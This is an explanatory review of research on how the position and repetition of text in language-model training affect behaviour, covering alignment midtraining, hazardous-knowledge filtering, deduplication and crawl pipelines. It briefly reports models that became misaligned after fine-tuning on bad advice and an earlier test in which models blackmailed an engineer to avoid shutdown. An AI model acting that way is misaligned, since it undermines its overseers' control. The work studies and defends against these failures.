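No starting point was best for everything. With ordinary text generation, starting at 20% or 60% often produced the models that were hardest to push into harmful behaviour, and the advantage was clearest after further, harmless fine-tuning. Starting at the beginning worked better with a generation method designed to steer the model toward safer output. Earlier starts also made the models' internal activations separate safe from harmful examples more cleanly.

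The design implies that each intervention, once started, ran to the end of pretraining. If so, a later start meant less treated text, and the benefits of starting at 20% or 60% can't come from having more of it. But the treatment would also have covered the end of the run in every version, so this experiment, like Tice's, doesn't show what happens when treatment comes early and then stops.

### Whether filtering must cover the late stage

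Developers can also try to shape a model by leaving text out. If text near the end of a run has an outsized effect, a filter that covers only the main part of pretraining might be easy to undo. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) come closest to testing this in *Deep Ignorance*. They trained models with 6.9 billion weights on 500 billion tokens of web text, then on 50 billion more in a late stage. Tice and colleagues later used the unfiltered model as the starting point for several of their own models.

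O'Brien and colleagues used two filters to keep models from learning information useful for building a biological weapon. The strict filter removed every document that contained at least two terms from a list of 6,178, such as the names of certain viruses and laboratory techniques. The looser one passed those documents to a small classifier, which put back the ones it judged harmless. They then tested the models with multiple-choice questions on biology related to such weapons, scored in two formats. Guessing gives a score of about 25%.

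| Filter during pretraining | Filter during the late stage | Average score on the hazardous topics |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | None | 39.7% |
| Strict | Strict | 29.9% |
| Strict | Looser | 30.4% |
| Looser | Looser | 30.5% |
| Looser | Strict | 31.0% |

Every filtered model scored far below the unfiltered one, with little change in general knowledge. Changing the late filter from looser to strict lowered the score by half a point in one case and raised it by half a point in the other, so its strictness hardly mattered. But the experiment can't show whether a developer could skip late-stage filtering, because every filtered model had some filter in that stage.

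The team also trained the finished models on up to 305 million tokens of scientific papers on the hazardous topics, over about 10,000 steps. The filtered models recovered much less of that knowledge than models whose developers had tried to suppress it in post-training. When the further training used unrelated text, the filtered models recovered none of it, while the suppression methods quickly stopped working.

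An unfiltered late stage would be a much harsher test than the fine-tuning test. The strict filter removed 9.4% of the documents in the late mix, and the looser one removed 5.0%. If those documents were of average length, they contained between 2.5 and 4.7 billion tokens, about ten times as much as the team used in fine-tuning. The peak learning rate was also 15 times higher in the late stage. Many of the removed documents were probably harmless, which narrows the gap, but the fine-tuning result still can't replace the missing comparison. The late mix is likely to contain text about AI because O'Brien and colleagues raised its share of academic papers to about 23%.

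Until someone tests it, filtering both stages is the safer choice. The test would take fairly little compute, because the team released its models from before the late stage. Another group could train a filtered one on the unfiltered late mix, which is a tenth of the length of pretraining.

O'Brien and colleagues also tried adding false information to the late stage. They had Claude rewrite papers on the hazardous topics to include errors, hoping that wrong beliefs would be harder to correct later than ignorance. This gave no convincing improvement over filtering. They suspect the errors never formed a consistent false picture because Claude rewrote each paper separately. Tice's documents, by contrast, described the same kinds of behaviour thousands of times.

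### When later training points the other way

Tice and colleagues also tested whether their effect would survive more training by fine-tuning the post-trained models on another 728 million tokens of multiple-choice questions and Python code. Misalignment rates mostly stayed at their post-training levels, although earlier research had suggested that models drift back toward the tendencies they learned in pretraining.

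The effect of late text about good behaviour lasted through unrelated training, but the text did not reliably protect models against training that pushed them toward harm. Models fine-tuned on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless sports advice often become misaligned on unrelated subjects too. This happened to all of Tice's models, including those trained on text about well-behaved AIs.

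Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) examined that kind of conflict in *Stress-Testing Alignment Midtraining*. They invented a world in which an AI clerk assigns trading crews to voyages, and wrote two sets of documents about how such clerks decide. In one set, the clerk follows a charter, a list of rules about which crew qualifies and whose turn it is, while in the other it always picks the cheapest crew. Because the names and rules were invented, the models were unlikely to have learned the answer in pretraining.

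The main model, GLM-4.5-Air, has about 110 billion weights. The team continued its pretraining on 190 million tokens of one set of documents, mixed with an equal amount of replay. They then trained it to follow ordinary instructions and finally fine-tuned it on 8,192 examples of the clerk's task. In every example, the charter and the lowest price led to the same crew, so the examples favoured neither motive.

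The team then tested the models on cases where the two motives favoured different crews. The model trained on documents about the charter followed it 90% of the time, and the model trained on documents about low prices chose the cheapest crew 92% of the time. So the late documents determined how each model interpreted ambiguous examples.

In a second version, the team replaced 164 of the 8,192 examples, or 2%, with cases that favoured the opposite motive. The charter model then followed the charter only 13% of the time. The price model still chose the cheapest crew in 46% of cases, perhaps because choosing the cheapest option is a familiar idea from pretraining. The paper gives the total length of the conflicting examples as 45,000 tokens in one place and 80,000 in another. By either figure, the late documents contained more than 2,000 times as many tokens.

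Position probably isn't the main reason the most recent text appears to have such a large advantage here. The other 8,028 examples gave the model no information about which motive to follow, so the 164 were the only direct evidence in the fine-tuning data. They also had the same format as the test, unlike most of the documents. The team didn't measure the effect of order, which would have required putting the conflicting examples before the documents in some runs.

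More late text didn't solve the problem. Baines and colleagues tried between 1 million and 1 billion tokens of it on three models, and the fine-tuning examples generally made more difference than the amount of late text. Before the conflicting examples, the charter model kept following the charter as the charter's choice became more expensive, but afterwards it gave up more readily as the price rose.

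The change appeared in the models' choices but not in conversation. The charter models with and without conflicting examples recited the charter about equally well, and both gave answers stating a preference for following rules over making a profit. A developer who only asked a model about its values would have missed the change.

The documents were also less useful for rules that the fine-tuning didn't demonstrate. The team's fine-tuning examples used only five of the charter's seven clauses, and fine-tuning alone was enough to teach those five. For the other two, late documents raised the share of correct choices from 19% to 53% in GLM-4.5-Air, and from 26% to 37% in a model with 27 billion weights. The gains shrank when the team used plain descriptions of the two clauses instead of documents that showed an AI applying them.

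### Why some effects survive reinforcement learning

Late text seems to have less effect on a model's behaviour when it is followed by reinforcement learning than when it is followed by fine-tuning on examples. Baines and colleagues tested reinforcement learning in place of fine-tuning on the ambiguous examples, using a different model from Google's Gemma 4 family. They added the weight changes from the late documents to Google's own post-trained version. After ordinary fine-tuning, the charter documents raised the rate of charter-following by 34% over a control. After reinforcement learning without written reasoning, the gain was only 8%, and the model mostly chose the cheapest crew.

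When the model was allowed to reason in writing first, it often used ideas from the charter to narrow down the options, sometimes quoting it word for word, and then chose the cheapest crew anyway. The model could still recall the text from its weights, but the text had less influence on its choice. The team couldn't tell whether the model had forgotten some of the rules or was ignoring them.

Anthropic's researchers report better results with their own models. In earlier tests, models had sometimes done things like blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. To address this, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, trained Claude on documents about its constitution, which sets out the values the company wants it to have. According to Baines and colleagues, this improved behaviour in tests that the training hadn't covered, and the improvement could last through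 reinforcement learning.

Anthropic's shorter account, *Teaching Claude why*, adds that fictional stories about AIs behaving admirably also helped, even though they looked nothing like the tests. Fiction produced weak results in Tice's much smaller models. The difference may be due to model size, as Tice and colleagues suspected, or Anthropic may have written more suitable stories.

Another group at Anthropic combined late-training documents about a model's intended values with later fine-tuning on examples of good behaviour. They kept the documents at 41 million tokens and varied the number of fine-tuning examples from 1,250 to 80,000. At every number they tried, the combination led to less misaligned behaviour than fine-tuning alone.

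OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) reports less encouraging results. According to Baines and colleagues' summary, the effects of late documents tended to disappear during reasoning-focused post-training, and there was no clear improvement on more realistic conversations and tasks.

The clearest difference between these studies is whether later training was consistent with the late text. In the Anthropic experiment with 41 million tokens, the fine-tuning examples were meant to teach the same values as the documents. In Baines's experiments, the documents worked when later examples did not address the motive, and mostly failed when a few examples contradicted it. This is the best-supported explanation for the different results, since Baines's team changed only 2% of the fine-tuning data and kept the rest of the training the same.

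The disagreement between OpenAI and Anthropic remains partly unexplained, as does the weak effect after reinforcement learning in Baines's own tests, where the task rewarded both motives equally. The two companies used different models, documents, rewards and tests, and any of these could be responsible for their disagreement. Baines and colleagues also ran most of their conditions only once, on a simple invented task, and they expect the large companies to have better methods than the public ones the team copied. Of all these teams, only Tice and colleagues compared the same kind of document at different positions, and their post-training included no reinforcement learning.

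The amount of late text may matter more when later training is merely unrelated to it. Brazilek and Tidmarsh trained an 8-billion-weight model on a few thousand synthetic documents (about 5 million tokens) that linked AI assistants with compassion for animals. It scored 77% on their test of moral reasoning about animals, compared with 40% for a model trained on questions and answers with the same message. The documents had an advantage in this comparison because they contained about 27 times as many relevant tokens.

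According to the paper's abstract, the advantage disappeared after 5,000 examples of ordinary instruction-following, but according to its list of contributions, the gains survive conventional fine-tuning. Tice's models kept much of their advantage through about 4 billion tokens of post-training, but they had been trained on roughly 100 times as much late text.

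## What an author can expect when the position is unknown

In nearly all the experiments so far, a researcher or developer chose where in the training run a text would go. Someone who posts an essay on the web can't choose its position and usually never learns it. Suppose an author posts an essay of 2,000 tokens, or about 1,500 English words, on their own website. Olmo 3 is a good model for tracing what would happen to the essay, because its pipeline is public. With most other models, outsiders can only guess.

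### From the website to the training run

The essay can enter the training data only if a crawler copies the page. A website's owner can use a file named robots.txt to ask crawlers to stay away, so an author who publishes on someone else's platform depends on that platform's settings. Common Crawl decides which pages to visit and how often, and it can drop a site. Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024) report in *Dated Data* that Common Crawl removed New York Times articles from its recent archives over copyright concerns and stopped collecting them.

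The developer then chooses which crawls to use. According to *Olmo 3*, the team used 104 crawls, with a cutoff of 31 December 2024. An essay posted in January 2025 was therefore too late for the model, even though the team's report on it came out in December 2025.

An essay in ordinary English would probably pass the first filters. If the same text also appeared on other sites, deduplication would usually keep one copy. A classifier trained partly on chatbot conversations as examples of good text would then rank the essay against other pages on its topic. The team's trial runs had also favoured pages about science and software, so an essay on programming had a better chance than an equally well-ranked essay on most other subjects. About a third of the web documents left after deduplication went into the training mix (3.15 billion of 9.67 billion), but a particular essay's chance could be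 far from a third because it depended largely on the essay's topic and score.

Software then shuffled the mix. The essay took up about a quarter of one 8,192-token sequence and about one two-thousandth of a batch. The smaller Olmo 3 model trained for roughly 1.4 million steps, and a single copy of the essay directly affected the weights at only one of them. The other documents in the sequence were there by chance. They usually don't matter, because developers often stop the model from using one document to predict the next. According to the *Trillion 7B Technical Report*, Trillion Labs instead packed English and non-English documents together and let its Korean-focused model use all of them as context, so the update from an English essay could depend partly on a Korean page that happened to precede it.

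The smaller Olmo 3 model trained on all 5.93 trillion tokens of the mix, but the team stopped pretraining the larger one at 5.5 trillion. If the software shuffled the whole mix evenly, a page that appeared in it once had about a 7% chance of falling in the part the larger model didn't train on.

The essay might then appear again in the late mix, which used 18.3 million of the 965 million documents in the team's high-quality web collection for mid-training. An essay in that collection therefore had about a 1 in 53 chance of being selected, compared with about 1 in 530 for a page picked at random from all the deduplicated web text. An ordinary essay is not used in post-training.

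### The chance of a late position

If the software places one copy uniformly at random, the copy has a 10% chance of falling in the last tenth of the run and a 90% chance of falling earlier. With k copies placed independently, the chance that all of them fall earlier is 0.9ᵏ, so

chance that at least one copy falls in the last tenth = 1 − 0.9ᵏ

For any other final fraction f of the run, 1 − f replaces 0.9. On average, the latest copy appears k / (k + 1) of the way through the run.

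| Independent copies | Chance of a copy in the last tenth | Chance of a copy in the last hundredth | Average position of the latest copy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 10% | 1% | 0.50 |
| 2 | 19% | 2% | 0.67 |
| 5 | 41% | 5% | 0.83 |
| 7 | 52% | 7% | 0.88 |
| 10 | 65% | 10% | 0.91 |

A later copy doesn't always have a stronger effect, because text in the final hundredth of a run changes the weights very little if the learning rate has fallen almost to zero. The last tenth as a whole is usually a good position for a document, but even with ten independently placed copies, there is about a one-in-three chance that none lands there.

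The formula works best when the developer repeats a document on purpose and the software shuffles each copy separately. The seven copies that the Olmo 3 team allowed for its best pages would give a 52% chance.

It also works for different essays by the same author, because deduplication doesn't treat them as copies. If 50 of an author's essays enter the mix once each, the chance that at least one falls in the last tenth is 99.5%, and on average about five will. Luck with position therefore matters much less for an argument the author makes in many essays than for a sentence that appears in only one.

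### Which copies survive

Copies that other people make are much less independent. Developers usually remove near-copies with a method called MinHash, and its chance of catching a copy depends on how much text the copy shares with another document.

*FineWeb2* (2025), which describes a web collection covering more than a thousand languages, gives the settings its team used. The software breaks each document into overlapping sequences of five words. The similarity s of two documents is the number of sequences they share, divided by the number of distinct sequences in either one. The software then computes 14 groups of 8 numbers for each document, in such a way that each number matches between the two documents with probability s. It treats the documents as duplicates if all eight numbers match in any group, so

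chance of treating two documents as duplicates = 1 − (1 − s⁸)¹⁴

The table applies this formula to the 1,500-word essay, assuming that no five-word sequence occurs in it twice.

| Second document | Similarity to the essay | Chance that the software treats it as a duplicate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Repost with 50 new words at the top | 97% | Almost 100% |
| Revised version with 50 scattered words changed | 71% | 62% |
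| 1,000-word reply that quotes 300 words in a row | 13% | Almost 0% |
| Translation | About 0% | Almost 0% |

Reposting a document unchanged gains nothing if the developer keeps one copy of each group of duplicates. A reply survives as a separate document with its own position in the training run, and so does a translation if the developer keeps pages in that language. The Olmo 3 team kept only English pages. Even a light revision can survive alongside the original, because changing one word in 30 breaks so many five-word sequences that both versions would survive deduplication more than a third of the time.

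The Olmo 3 team also looked for long passages repeated across documents. The software marked any passage of 500 bytes or more (about 80 words) that occurred more than once and kept at least one occurrence. A long quotation could therefore disappear from the reply or from the essay itself. The team ran this step separately on 57 parts of the collection, so the software compared a reply with the essay only if both were in the same part.

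Even when several copies of a page survive deduplication, a developer may still include or exclude them all together because their text is nearly the same. Suppose the developer includes one page in three. If each of ten copies is included or excluded independently, the chance that at least one lands in the last tenth of the training run is 29%. If all ten are included or excluded together, the chance is 22%. If deduplication leaves only one copy, it is 3%.

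Repeated crawls create copies of an essay even if no one reposts it. *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024) describes a worst case in which 100 crawls of 200 billion tokens each are identical. A random sample of 100 billion tokens would then contain some documents twice and a few four to eight times. A sample of a trillion tokens would contain each document about five times on average. The FineWeb team argued for removing duplicates only within each crawl, so a page that stays online for years would appear at several positions in the training run.

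FineWeb2 instead kept one copy from each group of duplicates across all the crawls and used the size of the group to decide how often to repeat that copy. In French, its filters rejected an unusually high share of the documents with no copies and of those with the most copies, so it included documents from groups of those sizes only once. It repeated documents up to ten times if their group size had the lowest rejection rate. An essay that a moderate number of sites had copied could therefore gain several independent positions.

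The *xGen-small Technical Report* (2025) describes a third approach, a pipeline that keeps several near-copies from each group and records how many crawls and sites each document appeared in. The same ten reposts could therefore occupy one position in Olmo 3, ten in FineWeb2, or some number in between.

### What an author can influence

An author has some influence over whether an essay enters the training data and how many related documents exist. The page has to be open to crawlers, and keeping it online through several crawls gives them more chances to find it. A clear, explanatory style also helps an essay pass many quality classifiers, but it may not be worth adopting if the essay is good because it is personal or strange.

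Being quoted and discussed is probably the most useful kind of repetition, since each discussion is a separate document. The evidence comes mainly from facts about invented people. In one *Hubble* experiment, Wei and colleagues inserted reworded versions of made-up biographies instead of identical copies, and the models could still supply the personal details. When the prompt gave only a person's name, the 8-billion-parameter model did better after training on many reworded versions than on the same number of exact copies. A model could learn a fact from an essay through readers' summaries in the same way.

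It is less clear that discussion helps a model remember the essay's wording. Wei and colleagues expected models to memorize inserted passages from popular books more strongly, because other pages in the training data were more likely to discuss those books. They found no noticeable difference in the 1-billion-weight model and only a slight one in the 8-billion-weight model.

The developer, not the author, chooses the shuffle, the learning-rate schedule, the late mix and the post-training, usually long after the author has published the essay and without knowing that it exists.

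### Old versions and the date a model reflects

Most developers shuffle old and new pages together, so a recent essay does not necessarily come late in pretraining. Meta, for one, did add newer web pages toward the end of Llama 3's pretraining. When several versions of a text exist, the number of copies of each version may matter more than its age.

Cheng and colleagues collected monthly versions of 5,000 heavily edited Wikipedia articles from April 2016 to April 2023 and measured how well various models predicted each version. They call the date of the best-predicted version the model's effective cutoff, which can differ from the cutoff the developer announces.

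RedPajama, an open family of models, was trained on a Wikipedia copy from March 2023, but it best predicted articles as they stood in about mid-2019. More than 80% of the Wikipedia articles that Cheng and colleagues found in its training data were versions from before 2023. Many came from Common Crawl, whose recent archives still contain old versions of articles copied to other sites. Another model, FalconRW, best predicted versions from around January 2020, even though its developers had excluded Wikipedia's own site from the training data.

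Pythia's training data deliberately included a March 2020 copy of Wikipedia three times, and the model's effective cutoff closely matched that month. The version of Pythia trained on deduplicated text had an earlier effective cutoff that no longer matched as closely.

Cheng and colleagues measured predictions and didn't ask the models questions, so a model with an old effective cutoff might still answer some questions with newer facts. They also didn't vary the order of the text, and the number of copies explains their results well without it. Order and number may still be linked. In a random shuffle of four old copies and one new copy of a text, the model trains on an old copy last 80% of the time.

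An author who corrects an essay faces the same problem if the earlier version stays on other sites. Some developers, including the Olmo 3 team, reduce it by keeping the newest copy in each group of duplicates. *Building a Large Japanese Web Corpus for Large Language Models* (2024) reports that fewer than 20% of the pages crawled around 2020 remained after this step. But this only works when the versions are similar enough for the software to group them.

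A single model can also have several cutoffs. The Allen Institute's article *knowledge cutoffs* (2025) notes that even a recent crawl can include outdated pages. The institute's Olmo 3 was trained on web pages collected up to December 2024 and a Wikipedia copy from March 2023.

### How the next model changes the position

Each new pretraining run gives the essay a new position. *Paloma* (2023), a benchmark for language models, explains how hard it is to keep the order the same even on purpose. Two teams with identical documents would need the same random seed, tokenizer and sequence length, plus the same batch size to make every step identical. Developers change most of these between models, along with the documents.

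An essay that appears 95% of the way through one model's pretraining is no more likely than any other to appear late in the next model's. Its chance of being included is more consistent from model to model, because similar classifiers will probably give it a similar score. The main exception is when a developer builds a new model by continuing to train an old one, since the old model's weights keep whatever trace the essay left.

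The broad effect of different kinds of text seems to be more stable. *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026) examines models with 160 million and 410 million weights, trained several times with different random starting weights and data orders. The kinds of text with the highest and lowest estimated contributions changed over training in much the same way in every run. This suggests the order of the documents had little effect on what models gained from whole categories of text, but it doesn't show that a single document would have the same effect in every run.

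Changing the order of the training text also affects a model's predictions on text outside its training data. Banaei and colleagues compared two official versions of the same OLMo 2 training stage that used the same text in different orders. For documents that neither version had trained on, the average difference in predictions was almost zero, but the standard deviation was 0.0075 nats per token, about a third of the average effect of training on a document once. Small differences between two models' predictions of one essay are therefore weak evidence about its position in either run.

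No known study has measured how position changes the effect of one real author's ordinary writing. Banaei and colleagues came closest when they inserted thousands of real documents at scattered positions in that stage. By the end of the stage, early and late documents had about the same effect.

Individual documents differed much more. Across matched pairs, the standard deviation of the effect was 0.031 nats per token, larger than the average effect. In about 15% of pairs, the model's prediction improved less on the document it had trained on than on the one left out. For any one document in that stage, other differences probably mattered more than its position. But the documents were scientific papers, encyclopedia pages and forum posts by many different people, and all of their positions fell near the very end of training, so the result can't show what would happen to one person's essays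 scattered across a whole run.
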